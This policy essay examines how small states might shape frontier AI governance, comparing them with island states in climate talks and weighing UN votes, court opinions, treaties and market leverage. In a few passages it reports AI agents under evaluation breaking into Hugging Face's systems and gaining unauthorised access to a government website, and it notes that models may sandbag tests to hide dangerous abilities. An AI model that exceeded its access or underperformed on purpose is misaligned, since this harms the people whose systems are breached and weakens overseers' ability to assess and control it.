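In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later, after the Call for Control and Balakrishnan's speech, the American government still saw no need for global controls, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). President Trump had also played down the danger, and the UN Secretary-General responded by warning about it (Otago Daily Times' *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*).

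Støre, a critic of Trump's view, summarised it for the Wall Street Journal as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." The view reflects a serious objection to international rules. If American companies obeyed a rule and Chinese companies secretly ignored it, China could take the lead in a technology with obvious military uses. The natural answer is verification, which the Norwegian and Finnish text would assign to a new institution. American officials would have to believe that the checks could catch cheating, and nobody has yet shown that checks can do this for frontier AI on an international scale.

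Carney has suggested a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Zeff and colleagues note, however, that AI has been driving American economic growth and stock market gains. An administration that counts on the AI boom has little reason to welcome constraints from abroad.

China has been more accommodating. The Irish Times reports that it does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework. This position would fit Singapore's idea of a UN convention better than it would fit the Call for Control or the Paris Call, which Western governments led and China did not sign. But China risks little by being open to UN oversight while American opposition makes such oversight unlikely. Only a proposal by negotiators to have inspectors examine Chinese models would test its position.

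Trump and President Xi Jinping also discussed AI with each other in September. Balakrishnan welcomed this while acknowledging concerns that the resulting guardrails were thin. "You need to start somewhere," he said. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers, so it could protect small states better than a UN convention that neither superpower joined. But small states have no part in the talks and could do little if the two governments settled for very weak rules.

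## Which sources of the islands' climate influence exist for AI

The small-island bloc had a strong moral case on climate, science to support it, and members who mostly stayed united. Through the climate talks, it also had a forum that included the large emitters, allies among richer governments, and enough time to keep trying. Small states would need most of these, or good substitutes, to gain comparable influence over frontier AI.

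Researchers have compared AI with climate change before, mostly to work out which institutions to build. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds that both pose the same basic difficulty, because countries have to coordinate against a long-term danger despite their immediate economic interests. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately. All of this makes agreement harder, but small states may have some advantages on AI that the islands lacked.

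### Moral standing

According to Larson, as summarised by Betzold and colleagues, drawing attention to their extreme exposure to climate change made it easier for the islands to form coalitions with the EU and the more progressive developing countries. The argument worked because the harm was so unequal. Tuvalu, for example, could not expect to live with the two degrees of warming that a rich inland country could.

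Unlike climate change, the worst AI outcomes may not hit small islands hardest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). If so, people in Tuvalu have about as much to fear as people in Texas, and Tuvalu's ambassador can't claim to speak for the main victims. A president of Kiribati could also describe what the sea was doing to his country, but island leaders have no special evidence to offer about a runaway AI system.

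Small states can reply that they never consented to the risk, gain least from it and are least able to defend themselves. On consent, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body on the subject, cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

The benefits are also very concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had another 15%. Tuvalu once used a similar figure in the climate talks, pointing out that industrial countries together had produced about 75% of all the carbon dioxide people had ever emitted. But computing power is a poor measure of blame, because a data centre may never harm anyone outside its own country, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming.

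The self-defence argument is probably the best of the three. The panel finds that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has fewer means to withstand and limit the damage. This matters for any disaster short of extinction. An engineered disease would reach rich countries too, but they would probably get vaccines first. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

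These inequalities are real, but they divide rich and poor countries more than large and small ones. Bangladesh could make the same complaints as Fiji, on behalf of far more people. Norway and Singapore, two of the small states that have done the most about frontier risk, are among the richest and best-defended countries in the world. The moral case therefore suits the G77 better than it suits small states as a group.

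The islands needed a moral argument because the large emitters expected to suffer less from climate change than the islands would. If an AI catastrophe would also hit the United States and China, both governments have a selfish reason to prevent it. The main task is then to convince them that the danger is real, which scientists are better placed to do than island ambassadors.

### Agreed science and a measurable limit

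The IPCC is a popular model for AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats its mix of scientific assessment and policy-relevant advice as a blueprint for assessing AI risks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take on a similar role. It notes that the IPCC produced six main reports in 37 years, each closely tied to high-level climate policy.

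AI now has two efforts of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on the work of more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated representatives to its advisory group. The second, the UN's own panel, is probably more useful to small states, because the General Assembly appointed its members. Three of the 40 members come from AOSIS countries (Cabo Verde, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Singapore), but none from the alliance's Pacific members.

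The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works much faster than the IPCC. It published a preliminary report within a year of its creation. In September, it assessed an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the panel's press release about the assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio explained that loss of control requires a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system and not just in a laboratory.

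Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not have to approve the panel's findings. This spares the panel fights like the one Saudi Arabia put up over the 1.5°C report. However, a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has already accepted. Since the United States and China don't have to approve the panel's findings, they can ignore them without contradicting themselves.

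They may also question its independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Whether or not the donors influenced the panel's findings, the reported ties give a hostile government an easy excuse to reject them.

The science supports caution more than it supports any particular rule. The panel warned in July that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks may lead to catastrophe. In its assessment of the OpenAI incident, the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

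That position is sensible, but it gives a negotiator few specifics to use. By 2018 the IPCC could tell governments how many more centimetres the sea would rise at 2°C than at 1.5°C, but nobody can yet estimate how much mandatory testing would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

AI also has no measure equivalent to global temperature in climate talks. The obvious candidate is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. Leaders mentioned such thresholds in the Call for Control without defining them. Leading developers already set their own thresholds and have restricted some models that exceeded them, but the panel notes that they do so without standard tests or outside checks.

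Even with agreed thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a model had reached one:

- Models can memorise the answers to public tests during training.
- Many tests have become so easy that they no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.
- Some models may recognise that they are being tested, and could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose.

Climate scientists never had to worry that the atmosphere would cool down whenever somebody took out a thermometer.

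Computing power is easier to count, and the EU's AI Act uses the amount used in training to identify the models it presumes are riskiest. But the panel attributes recent progress partly to better training methods and partly to extra computing that models use after training, while working on a problem. A limit on training compute alone will therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

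The islands asked for a 1.5°C limit on warming before scientists had studied it much, and most of the research came later. A threshold for AI could also begin as a political demand, and it would not have to be a number. "No release before an independent test" is about as simple as 1.5°C, and anyone can see whether a company has complied. It would not settle what counts as a good test, which is most of the difficulty.

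The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone is often a more encouraging precedent than the climate talks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. AI most obviously lacks the alternative technology. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that destroyed ozone, but the UN panel reports that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked the Security Council for international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design, in effect asking governments to help find a substitute first.

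### Unity

A coalition's position is a compromise, so a country gives up less by joining when the other members want much the same thing. Betzold and colleagues therefore suggested that AOSIS might find it harder to stay united as the climate agenda grew, though they concluded that it had mostly held together. Its 39 members faced different degrees of danger. The Maldives and Tuvalu could lose their entire territory, while Belize and Cuba faced serious coastal damage but might be able to adapt. The threat was still similar enough for one delegate to say, "we can't fight amongst ourselves, because we are not the enemy."

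The 108 members of the Forum of Small States (FOSS) have much less in common than the island states do. Some host data centres for American companies. Others belong to NATO and rely on the United States for their defence, so quarrelling publicly with Washington over its AI industry would be risky for them. A very poor country such as Sierra Leone has more reason to worry about whether it can afford good AI.

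Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could divide small states much as forests divided AOSIS. The UN panel notes that these models let a country keep sensitive data at home and that the developer can't withdraw access. Both features appeal to governments that fear dependence. But other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can do almost nothing about it. Norway might see a ban on publishing the most dangerous models as protection, while Sierra Leone might see it as exclusion.

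China favours open models, so it has an interest in encouraging the second view. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to promote open-source models and warned of unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony".

However, small states may agree on more than their differences suggest. Almost none of them has a frontier developer, so compulsory testing would cost them little directly. AOSIS benefited from the same situation in the 1990s, when it asked other countries to cut emissions.

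A varied membership can even help a coalition. Betzold and colleagues describe James Sebenius's argument that a longer agenda lets countries that value different things trade support. Poorer small states could back testing rules if richer ones backed help with computing power and training. The G77 is far more diverse than FOSS, and trades of this kind help explain how it has held together. But the G77 is a negotiating group, and FOSS would have to become one before its members could make such deals.

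A smaller group seems more realistic. AOSIS started with 24 countries. The ten small states that signed the Call for Control could form the core, but they would need partners from the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific to plausibly represent small states.

### A forum the main actors need

Nearly every state joined the UNFCCC, including the largest emitters and the oil exporters. The talks made decisions by consensus, so rich countries that wanted a universal agreement also needed the islands to accept it. This gave the islands some influence when they threatened to walk out of the Paris talks.

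Nobody is negotiating a comparable treaty on AI, and the United States opposes the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the leaders did not reach a formal agreement on AI. A channel could stop an accident from turning into a military confrontation, which would be good for everyone, but it does not require developers to test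 anything.

The most important difference from climate change may be that the superpowers can settle matters between themselves. Every country produces emissions, and by the 1990s they were growing fastest in countries the first targets did not cover, so rich countries had good reason to want everyone in one agreement. In frontier AI, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters, so they could restrain most development with a deal of their own. They would need other countries mainly to stop developers from moving somewhere with weaker rules. That gives some influence to a small state with many data centres, but none to Tuvalu.

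Several scholars expect a patchwork of institutions instead of a single treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the possibility of a fragmented "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that two teams (Klein and Patrick; Roberts and others) cite climate change as an example. Climate rules and promises come from treaties, scientific bodies, UN agencies, small groups of countries and business coalitions. Some researchers think new AI treaties or institutions are infeasible in the near future and would rather strengthen existing bodies.

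They may well be right about what is feasible, but the comparison with climate makes AI governance look stronger than it is. The smaller climate bodies developed around a convention that nearly every country had joined. AI has many smaller bodies but no comparable central convention.

A patchwork of separate processes also disadvantages small states. A government with a handful of diplomats can't follow a dozen processes, while a large one can choose whichever suits it best. More meetings may give small states more chances to speak, but not necessarily more influence. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, used the Security Council debate to warn that hesitation today could lead to catastrophe tomorrow. The United States sent Kratsios to the same meeting to reject new global rules, and there is no sign that Brown's warning affected its position.

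The lack of a forum may not be permanent. There were no climate negotiations either when the islands first organised. The United States disliked binding climate targets but took part once those talks began. On AI, its government objects to the kind of body that talks might create. A new president or an AI accident worse than any so far could change that, but small states can't control either.

### Allies inside the powerful states

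In the 1990s, fossil fuel companies lobbied hard against what the islands wanted. By contrast, some of the people who build frontier AI have called for slower development. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had both done so before they briefed the Security Council on 23 September, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer, also spoke.

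Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can keep it safe, Xinhua reports. He asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify their capabilities.

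Altman also said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". This is close to what small states have argued, although he then spoke of governments "accountable to the people they serve", and the US government is not accountable to people in Tuvalu.

These appeals give small states supporting testimony from the people who make the product, which the islands mostly lacked. A government can dismiss an island ambassador as alarmist, but it is harder to dismiss the product's own makers that way. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, used their testimony when he told the Council that the executives were saying disaster prevention could not be left to them, and that "they are right". Any small state's delegate could cite the executives in the same way.

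In an essay in June, Amodei argued for mandatory third-party testing and wrote that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks (Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). His proposal is more specific than the Call for Control about who would enforce the rule.

There are good reasons to discount all this. The companies keep building frontier models while they ask for rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts Anthropic's position that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. That is a fair position, because a company that stopped alone might only hand its lead to a rival. But the offer commits Anthropic to little, since the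 conditions may never be met.

Companies that ask for rules can also benefit from them. In July Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models, after critics accused it of trying to restrict them. According to Quartz (2026), the company had declined to sign an industry letter, supported by the chipmaker Nvidia, that opposed such restrictions. Amodei said he favoured safety testing for all capable systems, open or closed. He may be sincere, but large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. The dispute also shows that the industry is divided over regulation, so small states can count on support from some companies at most.

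Anthropic has national loyalties too. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) promised to help advance America's lead in building powerful AI. He can consistently want both an American lead and global safety rules, but small states should not assume he would choose a rule over the lead if the two conflicted.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, thinks frequent incidents have shown that the companies can't regulate themselves. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls for governments to license AI systems and make executives criminally liable for significant harm, which goes well beyond anything the executives requested at the UN. If he is right, small states should quote the companies' warnings but not rely on their promises.

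The executives' greatest weakness as allies is that they did not change their own government's position. Kratsios rejected new global rules at the same meeting where the executives asked for them. On climate, the islands' best allies were European governments, which could vote, pay, pass laws and, unlike chief executives, ratify treaties.

A chief executive can, however, delay a model or let outsiders test it without waiting for a treaty, and small states may benefit from such decisions without having influenced them. A good test of whether a company is a real ally is whether it supports a specific rule that would delay its own product while its rivals go ahead. Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block models comes closer to meeting this test than the calls for common standards do, although the US government would presumably apply it to his American rivals too.

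### Time

AOSIS existed for 25 years before governments put the 1.5°C goal into a treaty. For most of that time, its diplomats could argue about roughly the same problem at each conference. Frontier AI is changing much faster, as the UN panel's figures on three tests show.

| Test | Earlier top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 36% in 2023 | About 95% in 2026 |
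| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions in many subjects) | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |

A model with high test scores isn't necessarily dangerous, and test results can mislead. A more practical measure is the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a person. The panel cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months. In July the panel expected agents to soon take on tasks that take people days or weeks, and by December leading models could often finish a day's work.

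The first UN Dialogue on AI took place in July 2026, and the second is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. If the trend in the length of tasks AI agents can handle continued, they would be able to handle tasks about three to six times as long by the second Dialogue. The islands took six years to get from publicly demanding a 1.5°C limit to a treaty. Over six years, agents that start with one-hour tasks would progress to tasks that take about seven months of full-time work at the slower rate, or more than a century at the faster rate. The trend can't be relied on for that long, but it suggests that a detailed rule for today's models could be out of date before governments agreed on it.

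Governments also need time to find out what to regulate. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. The Council on Foreign Relations counts time among the main obstacles to Anthropic's conditions for a pause, since countries would have to agree on the conditions and how to verify them while the technology kept advancing.

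However, AI politics also moves quickly. Between July and September 2026, a UN panel issued its first report and then investigated an incident, 20 governments called for mandatory testing, and three company heads asked the Security Council for cooperation. Climate negotiators took years to make comparable progress. One serious AI accident might also change minds everywhere within a week, while rising seas rarely produce a single event with that effect.

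A slow agreement could still be useful. A duty to test every model above some level of ability could apply to future generations of models without new negotiations, provided the tests kept up with them. Late climate action still prevents some warming, and a late AI rule would also help unless something irreversible had already happened. But Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent". If he is right, small states can't rely on a strategy that takes even six years, and should favour demands that a company or government could meet within months.

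### How the conditions compare

Small states could reduce their disunity by forming a smaller group around one demand, as the first members of AOSIS did. They can't slow the technology or make the United States negotiate. The lack of a forum probably hurts them most, because a moral argument, a scientific report or an executive's warning has to reach governments that would rather not act, and the climate talks kept those governments involved.

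| Condition | Island states on climate | Small states on frontier AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral standing | Clear early victims who had done little to cause the harm | Everyone may be at risk, but poor countries have less say and weaker defences | Partly present, but not specific to small states |
| Agreed science and a measurable limit | The IPCC and 1.5°C | Expert reports, with no agreed threshold or reliable test | Science partly present, limit missing |
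| Unity | 39 states with a similar threat | 108 states with different wealth, alliances and interests | Missing across FOSS, possible in a smaller group |
| A forum the main actors need | A near-universal convention that worked by consensus | No treaty talks, and a US government opposed to new global bodies | Missing |
| Allies inside powerful states | European governments, and later the United States | Some company heads, but not the White House | Present, but of doubtful reliability |
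| Time | 25 years from the founding of AOSIS to 1.5°C in a treaty | Models that change substantially within months | Mostly missing |

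## Votes, courts, treaties and markets as means of pressure

Small states can't make the United States negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, but they can win votes in the UN General Assembly, ask courts what the law already requires, or write a treaty among themselves. A few also own things that AI companies need, or have skills that larger governments want.

### Counting votes

The 108 members of FOSS hold 56% of the votes in the General Assembly. That is enough to pass an ordinary resolution, but if every country votes, it falls short of the two thirds needed for a resolution on peace and security. In practice two thirds is often easier to reach, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against. If 31 of the other 85 countries abstained or stayed away, only 162 votes would count, and the 108 FOSS votes would be enough to pass even a peace-and-security resolution.

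All this assumes that small states vote together. The FOSS membership list in the Singapore Cooperation Programme's *“FOSS for Good” Technical Assistance Package* includes 17 of the EU's 27 countries, which usually coordinate their votes at the UN. Without them, FOSS has 91 votes, short of a majority of the full Assembly.

Governments have voted on AI at the UN several times since late 2025. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records three votes on AI and weapons in December 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly voted on who should sit on the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in November one of its committees voted on a Russian-led text about AI governance.

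| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | 22 |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Russian-led text on AI governance (committee), November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

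Small states can win UN General Assembly votes on military AI without any support from the countries whose conduct they want to change. They were nearly unanimous on the autonomous weapons resolution. Among members of the Forum of Small States (FOSS), only Belarus and Burundi voted no, and only Nicaragua abstained. At least 89 members must have voted yes, even if every country that missed the vote belonged to FOSS. The United States and Russia still voted no, and China abstained. Every nuclear-armed state also voted against or abstained on a resolution demanding that people stay in control of nuclear command (RSIS, 2026).

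Members of the Forum of Small States (FOSS) split over Russia's November draft on AI governance. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus and Nicaragua among the co-sponsors, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the EU objected. The draft received only 79 votes in favour, so at least 29 FOSS members did not support it. It would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI, and it calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Since this seems fairly mild, many governments probably just didn't want to give Russia a diplomatic success.

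The resolution that created the scientific panel is a better model. Costa Rica and Spain guided it through the Assembly. When the Assembly moved to appoint the panel's members, the American delegate called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and demanded a recorded vote, according to the UN. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. American opposition is fairly new. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an AI resolution led by the United States by consensus (*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, 2024).

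The Assembly was able to set up the panel because it didn't need help from the United States. Small states could use the Assembly this way again, for example to ask the panel to investigate every serious AI incident or publish a list of the developers that let outsiders test their models. But a resolution telling developers to stop would need a government to enforce it.

Some small states have trouble keeping their votes. A country that falls two full years behind on its UN dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, and in February 2026 Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had only just paid enough to get back under the limit.

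### Asking the court about AI

Small states could use Vanuatu's climate case as a model for seeking an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly request such an opinion on any legal question. The Assembly could adapt the two-part climate question, reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), to ask what states must do to prevent significant harm to other countries from advanced AI systems that companies develop or run within their jurisdiction, and what legal consequences follow if they fail.

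The sponsors would probably do best to ask about every government's duties, without naming a country or a company. The climate request also listed sources for the judges to consider, including human rights treaties and the duty of due diligence. An AI request could add the Biological Weapons Convention.

Asking whether building frontier AI is legal at all would be riskier. In 1994 the Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no comprehensive ban, and could not decide whether a state might lawfully use the weapons when its own survival was at stake. Sponsors need few votes to make such a request, though. The 1994 request passed by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions.

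The duty to prevent harm applies before any harm occurs, so it could apply to AI even though no AI catastrophe has happened. In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the environmental risk before building a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border. The court reached this finding even though Nicaragua had failed to prove that the road caused it significant harm. By the same reasoning, a government that let a company release a dangerous model without any assessment could be in breach even if the model caused no harm.

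The probability of catastrophe is also very uncertain. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, addressed a similar problem in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities, which define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. This definition fits AI well, but the articles cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, such as running a chemical plant that leaks. It is unclear whether they would cover a model that helps someone abroad make a pathogen, and they probably wouldn't cover a cyber-attack.

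For cyber-attacks, the sponsors could rely on the older rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for health statistics. The damage seems to have been minor, but after such an incident a government would find it harder to argue that it could not have known what its companies' systems might do.

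The judges would have less to draw on than they had on climate. According to Northeastern University, the court measured due diligence partly by whether states did what the goals of the climate treaties required. AI has no equivalent treaty, so the judges would have to look to voluntary promises, the EU's AI Act and the UN panel's reports. They might well rule that governments must require some assessment of dangerous models, but they would be much less likely to specify which tests to require or what result should stop a release.

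It is also unclear which countries could complain. States owe the climate duty to the whole international community, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains, so a country can object without having suffered any damage. The judges might not extend this principle to AI, because AI systems are not shared in the way the atmosphere is. If they did, Tuvalu could formally object to careless oversight of AI in the United States.

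An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would have the most effect in countries whose courts and officials take international law seriously. Some of these, such as Ireland, are small states that host data centres, and they might hesitate to vote for a request that could add to their own duties. An opinion would also take time, as the climate opinion did when it came 28 months after the request. The court took only seven months for its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, but developers can release a new generation of AI models in that time.

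The Marshall Islands has already tried to enforce an advisory opinion about a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to do so, with help from Tony de Brum, who later brought together the High Ambition Coalition on climate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The judges dismissed those three cases in 2016, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

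### Treaties without the leading powers

Governments have written several disarmament treaties that the main military powers refused to join, including bans on landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. After talks that required consensus failed to produce a landmine ban, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing countries in October 1996 to sign one within about a year. Several small states were central to the effort. Austria wrote the early drafts and Norway hosted the final negotiations, while the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities, put pressure on governments.

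The 1997 Oslo conference on banning landmines could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it, and stayed out of the treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

Some evidence suggests that the landmine ban influenced countries outside it. President Obama limited American use of the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014 and said the aim was to join the treaty eventually. But the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, so the treaty did not cause that change. President Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020. President Biden largely restored them, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on a huge scale.

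Four small states, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, as did Poland. In December of that year the General Assembly still voted 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions, to promote the treaty. Countries can support a norm at the UN and still abandon it when they feel threatened.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has achieved even less. Austria, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort, and Costa Rica's ambassador, Elayne Whyte, chaired the negotiations. The text passed by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. By October 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. Norway and Finland, which later launched the Call for Control, have not joined, and both rely on NATO's nuclear protection.

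No government appears to have given up a single warhead because of the nuclear ban treaty. The landmine ban probably did better because armies could manage without mines, or at least thought they could until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The American and Chinese governments value frontier AI much more like nuclear weapons than like landmines.

A ban on frontier AI among countries that don't build it would be easy to write but would restrain almost nobody. Unlike makers of nuclear warheads, though, AI developers want to sell their products to people in other countries. Members of a treaty could agree not to buy or host any model that has not passed an independent test. This would affect companies even in countries that never joined, provided the members' market was big enough to matter to them.

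### Proposals for a coalition

The most ambitious version of this idea appears in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, released in 2025. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The paper starts from the weak position of countries that can't compete in the race to build it. Such a country can attach itself to a superpower and hope the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This strategy fails if the superpower loses control of its own system.

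One proposal is a binding agreement whose members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country crossed an agreed line in dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

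The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of the world's population, so early signatories would not face the superpowers alone. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see an advantage in isolating the other by joining.

Small states could not start this alone. Even if FOSS members averaged 10 million people, well above the real figure, they would have only about 13% of the world's population. They would need partners such as India or the larger EU countries.

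Washington could also deal with the coalition's members separately, offering one chips and threatening another's security guarantee, and wait for the agreement to unravel. The paper concedes that a superpower that believes superintelligence is close may accept almost any economic cost. Its self-defence clause seems the worst part for small states. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and small countries depend on that limit for their safety. If governments could treat research as an attack, stronger countries would soon exploit the precedent.

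Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies risks from advanced AI, start with the superpowers instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. MIRI argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter violations by the rest. This plan handles enforcement much better, but it assumes cooperation between the superpowers, which small states can't produce. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

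Other researchers advise countries outside the race to do nearly the opposite. Forethought, a research group, expects American companies to develop superintelligence first. It suggests that liberal democracies help the United States beat China and bargain for a share of the benefits while the United States still needs their help. Chatham House, a British institute, thinks deliberately aligning with one superpower is the most coherent path for many middle powers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise such countries to compete at adopting AI.

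These plans are sensible ways to avoid poverty and irrelevance, but they do little about catastrophic risk, and helping one side win could speed up the race. The choice depends largely on whether a government worries more about being left behind or about the technology getting out of control. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* puts safety first. It argues that because the superpowers have chosen to compete, middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere must now build safety frameworks, and that they will have to work closely with Silicon Valley to do it.

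### What small states own

Few small states control anything that frontier developers could not replace. The Bennett School (2026), a Cambridge policy institute, gives examples of bargaining power in the AI supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and purified silicon from Germany and South Korea, but none of these comes from a small state.

Among small states, Singapore comes closest to having market leverage over AI. By its government's count, it makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment. Austria has IMS Nanofabrication, one of very few makers of the machines that write the patterns for the most advanced chips, but Intel owns most of the company. A government can restrict exports from a foreign-owned factory in its territory, but the owner can then build its next factory elsewhere.

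Data centres are even easier to replace. They used about 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, which shows both how much the industry has built there and the burden it places on the country. In the United Arab Emirates, a FOSS member, a Stargate data centre was under construction in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. A threat to switch it off would be serious for its users, but it runs on American chips, and the US government can refuse to license more.

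Norway generates about 155 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, mostly from hydropower, compared with the 415 or so that all the world's data centres used in 2024. Norwegian homes and industry already need most of that electricity. Qatar produced roughly a third of the world's helium in 2024, and chip factories use helium for cooling. Rwanda is a major source of tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. Cutting off helium or tantalum would hurt companies and customers across the electronics industry, even if the aim were only to change how a handful of AI developers test their models.

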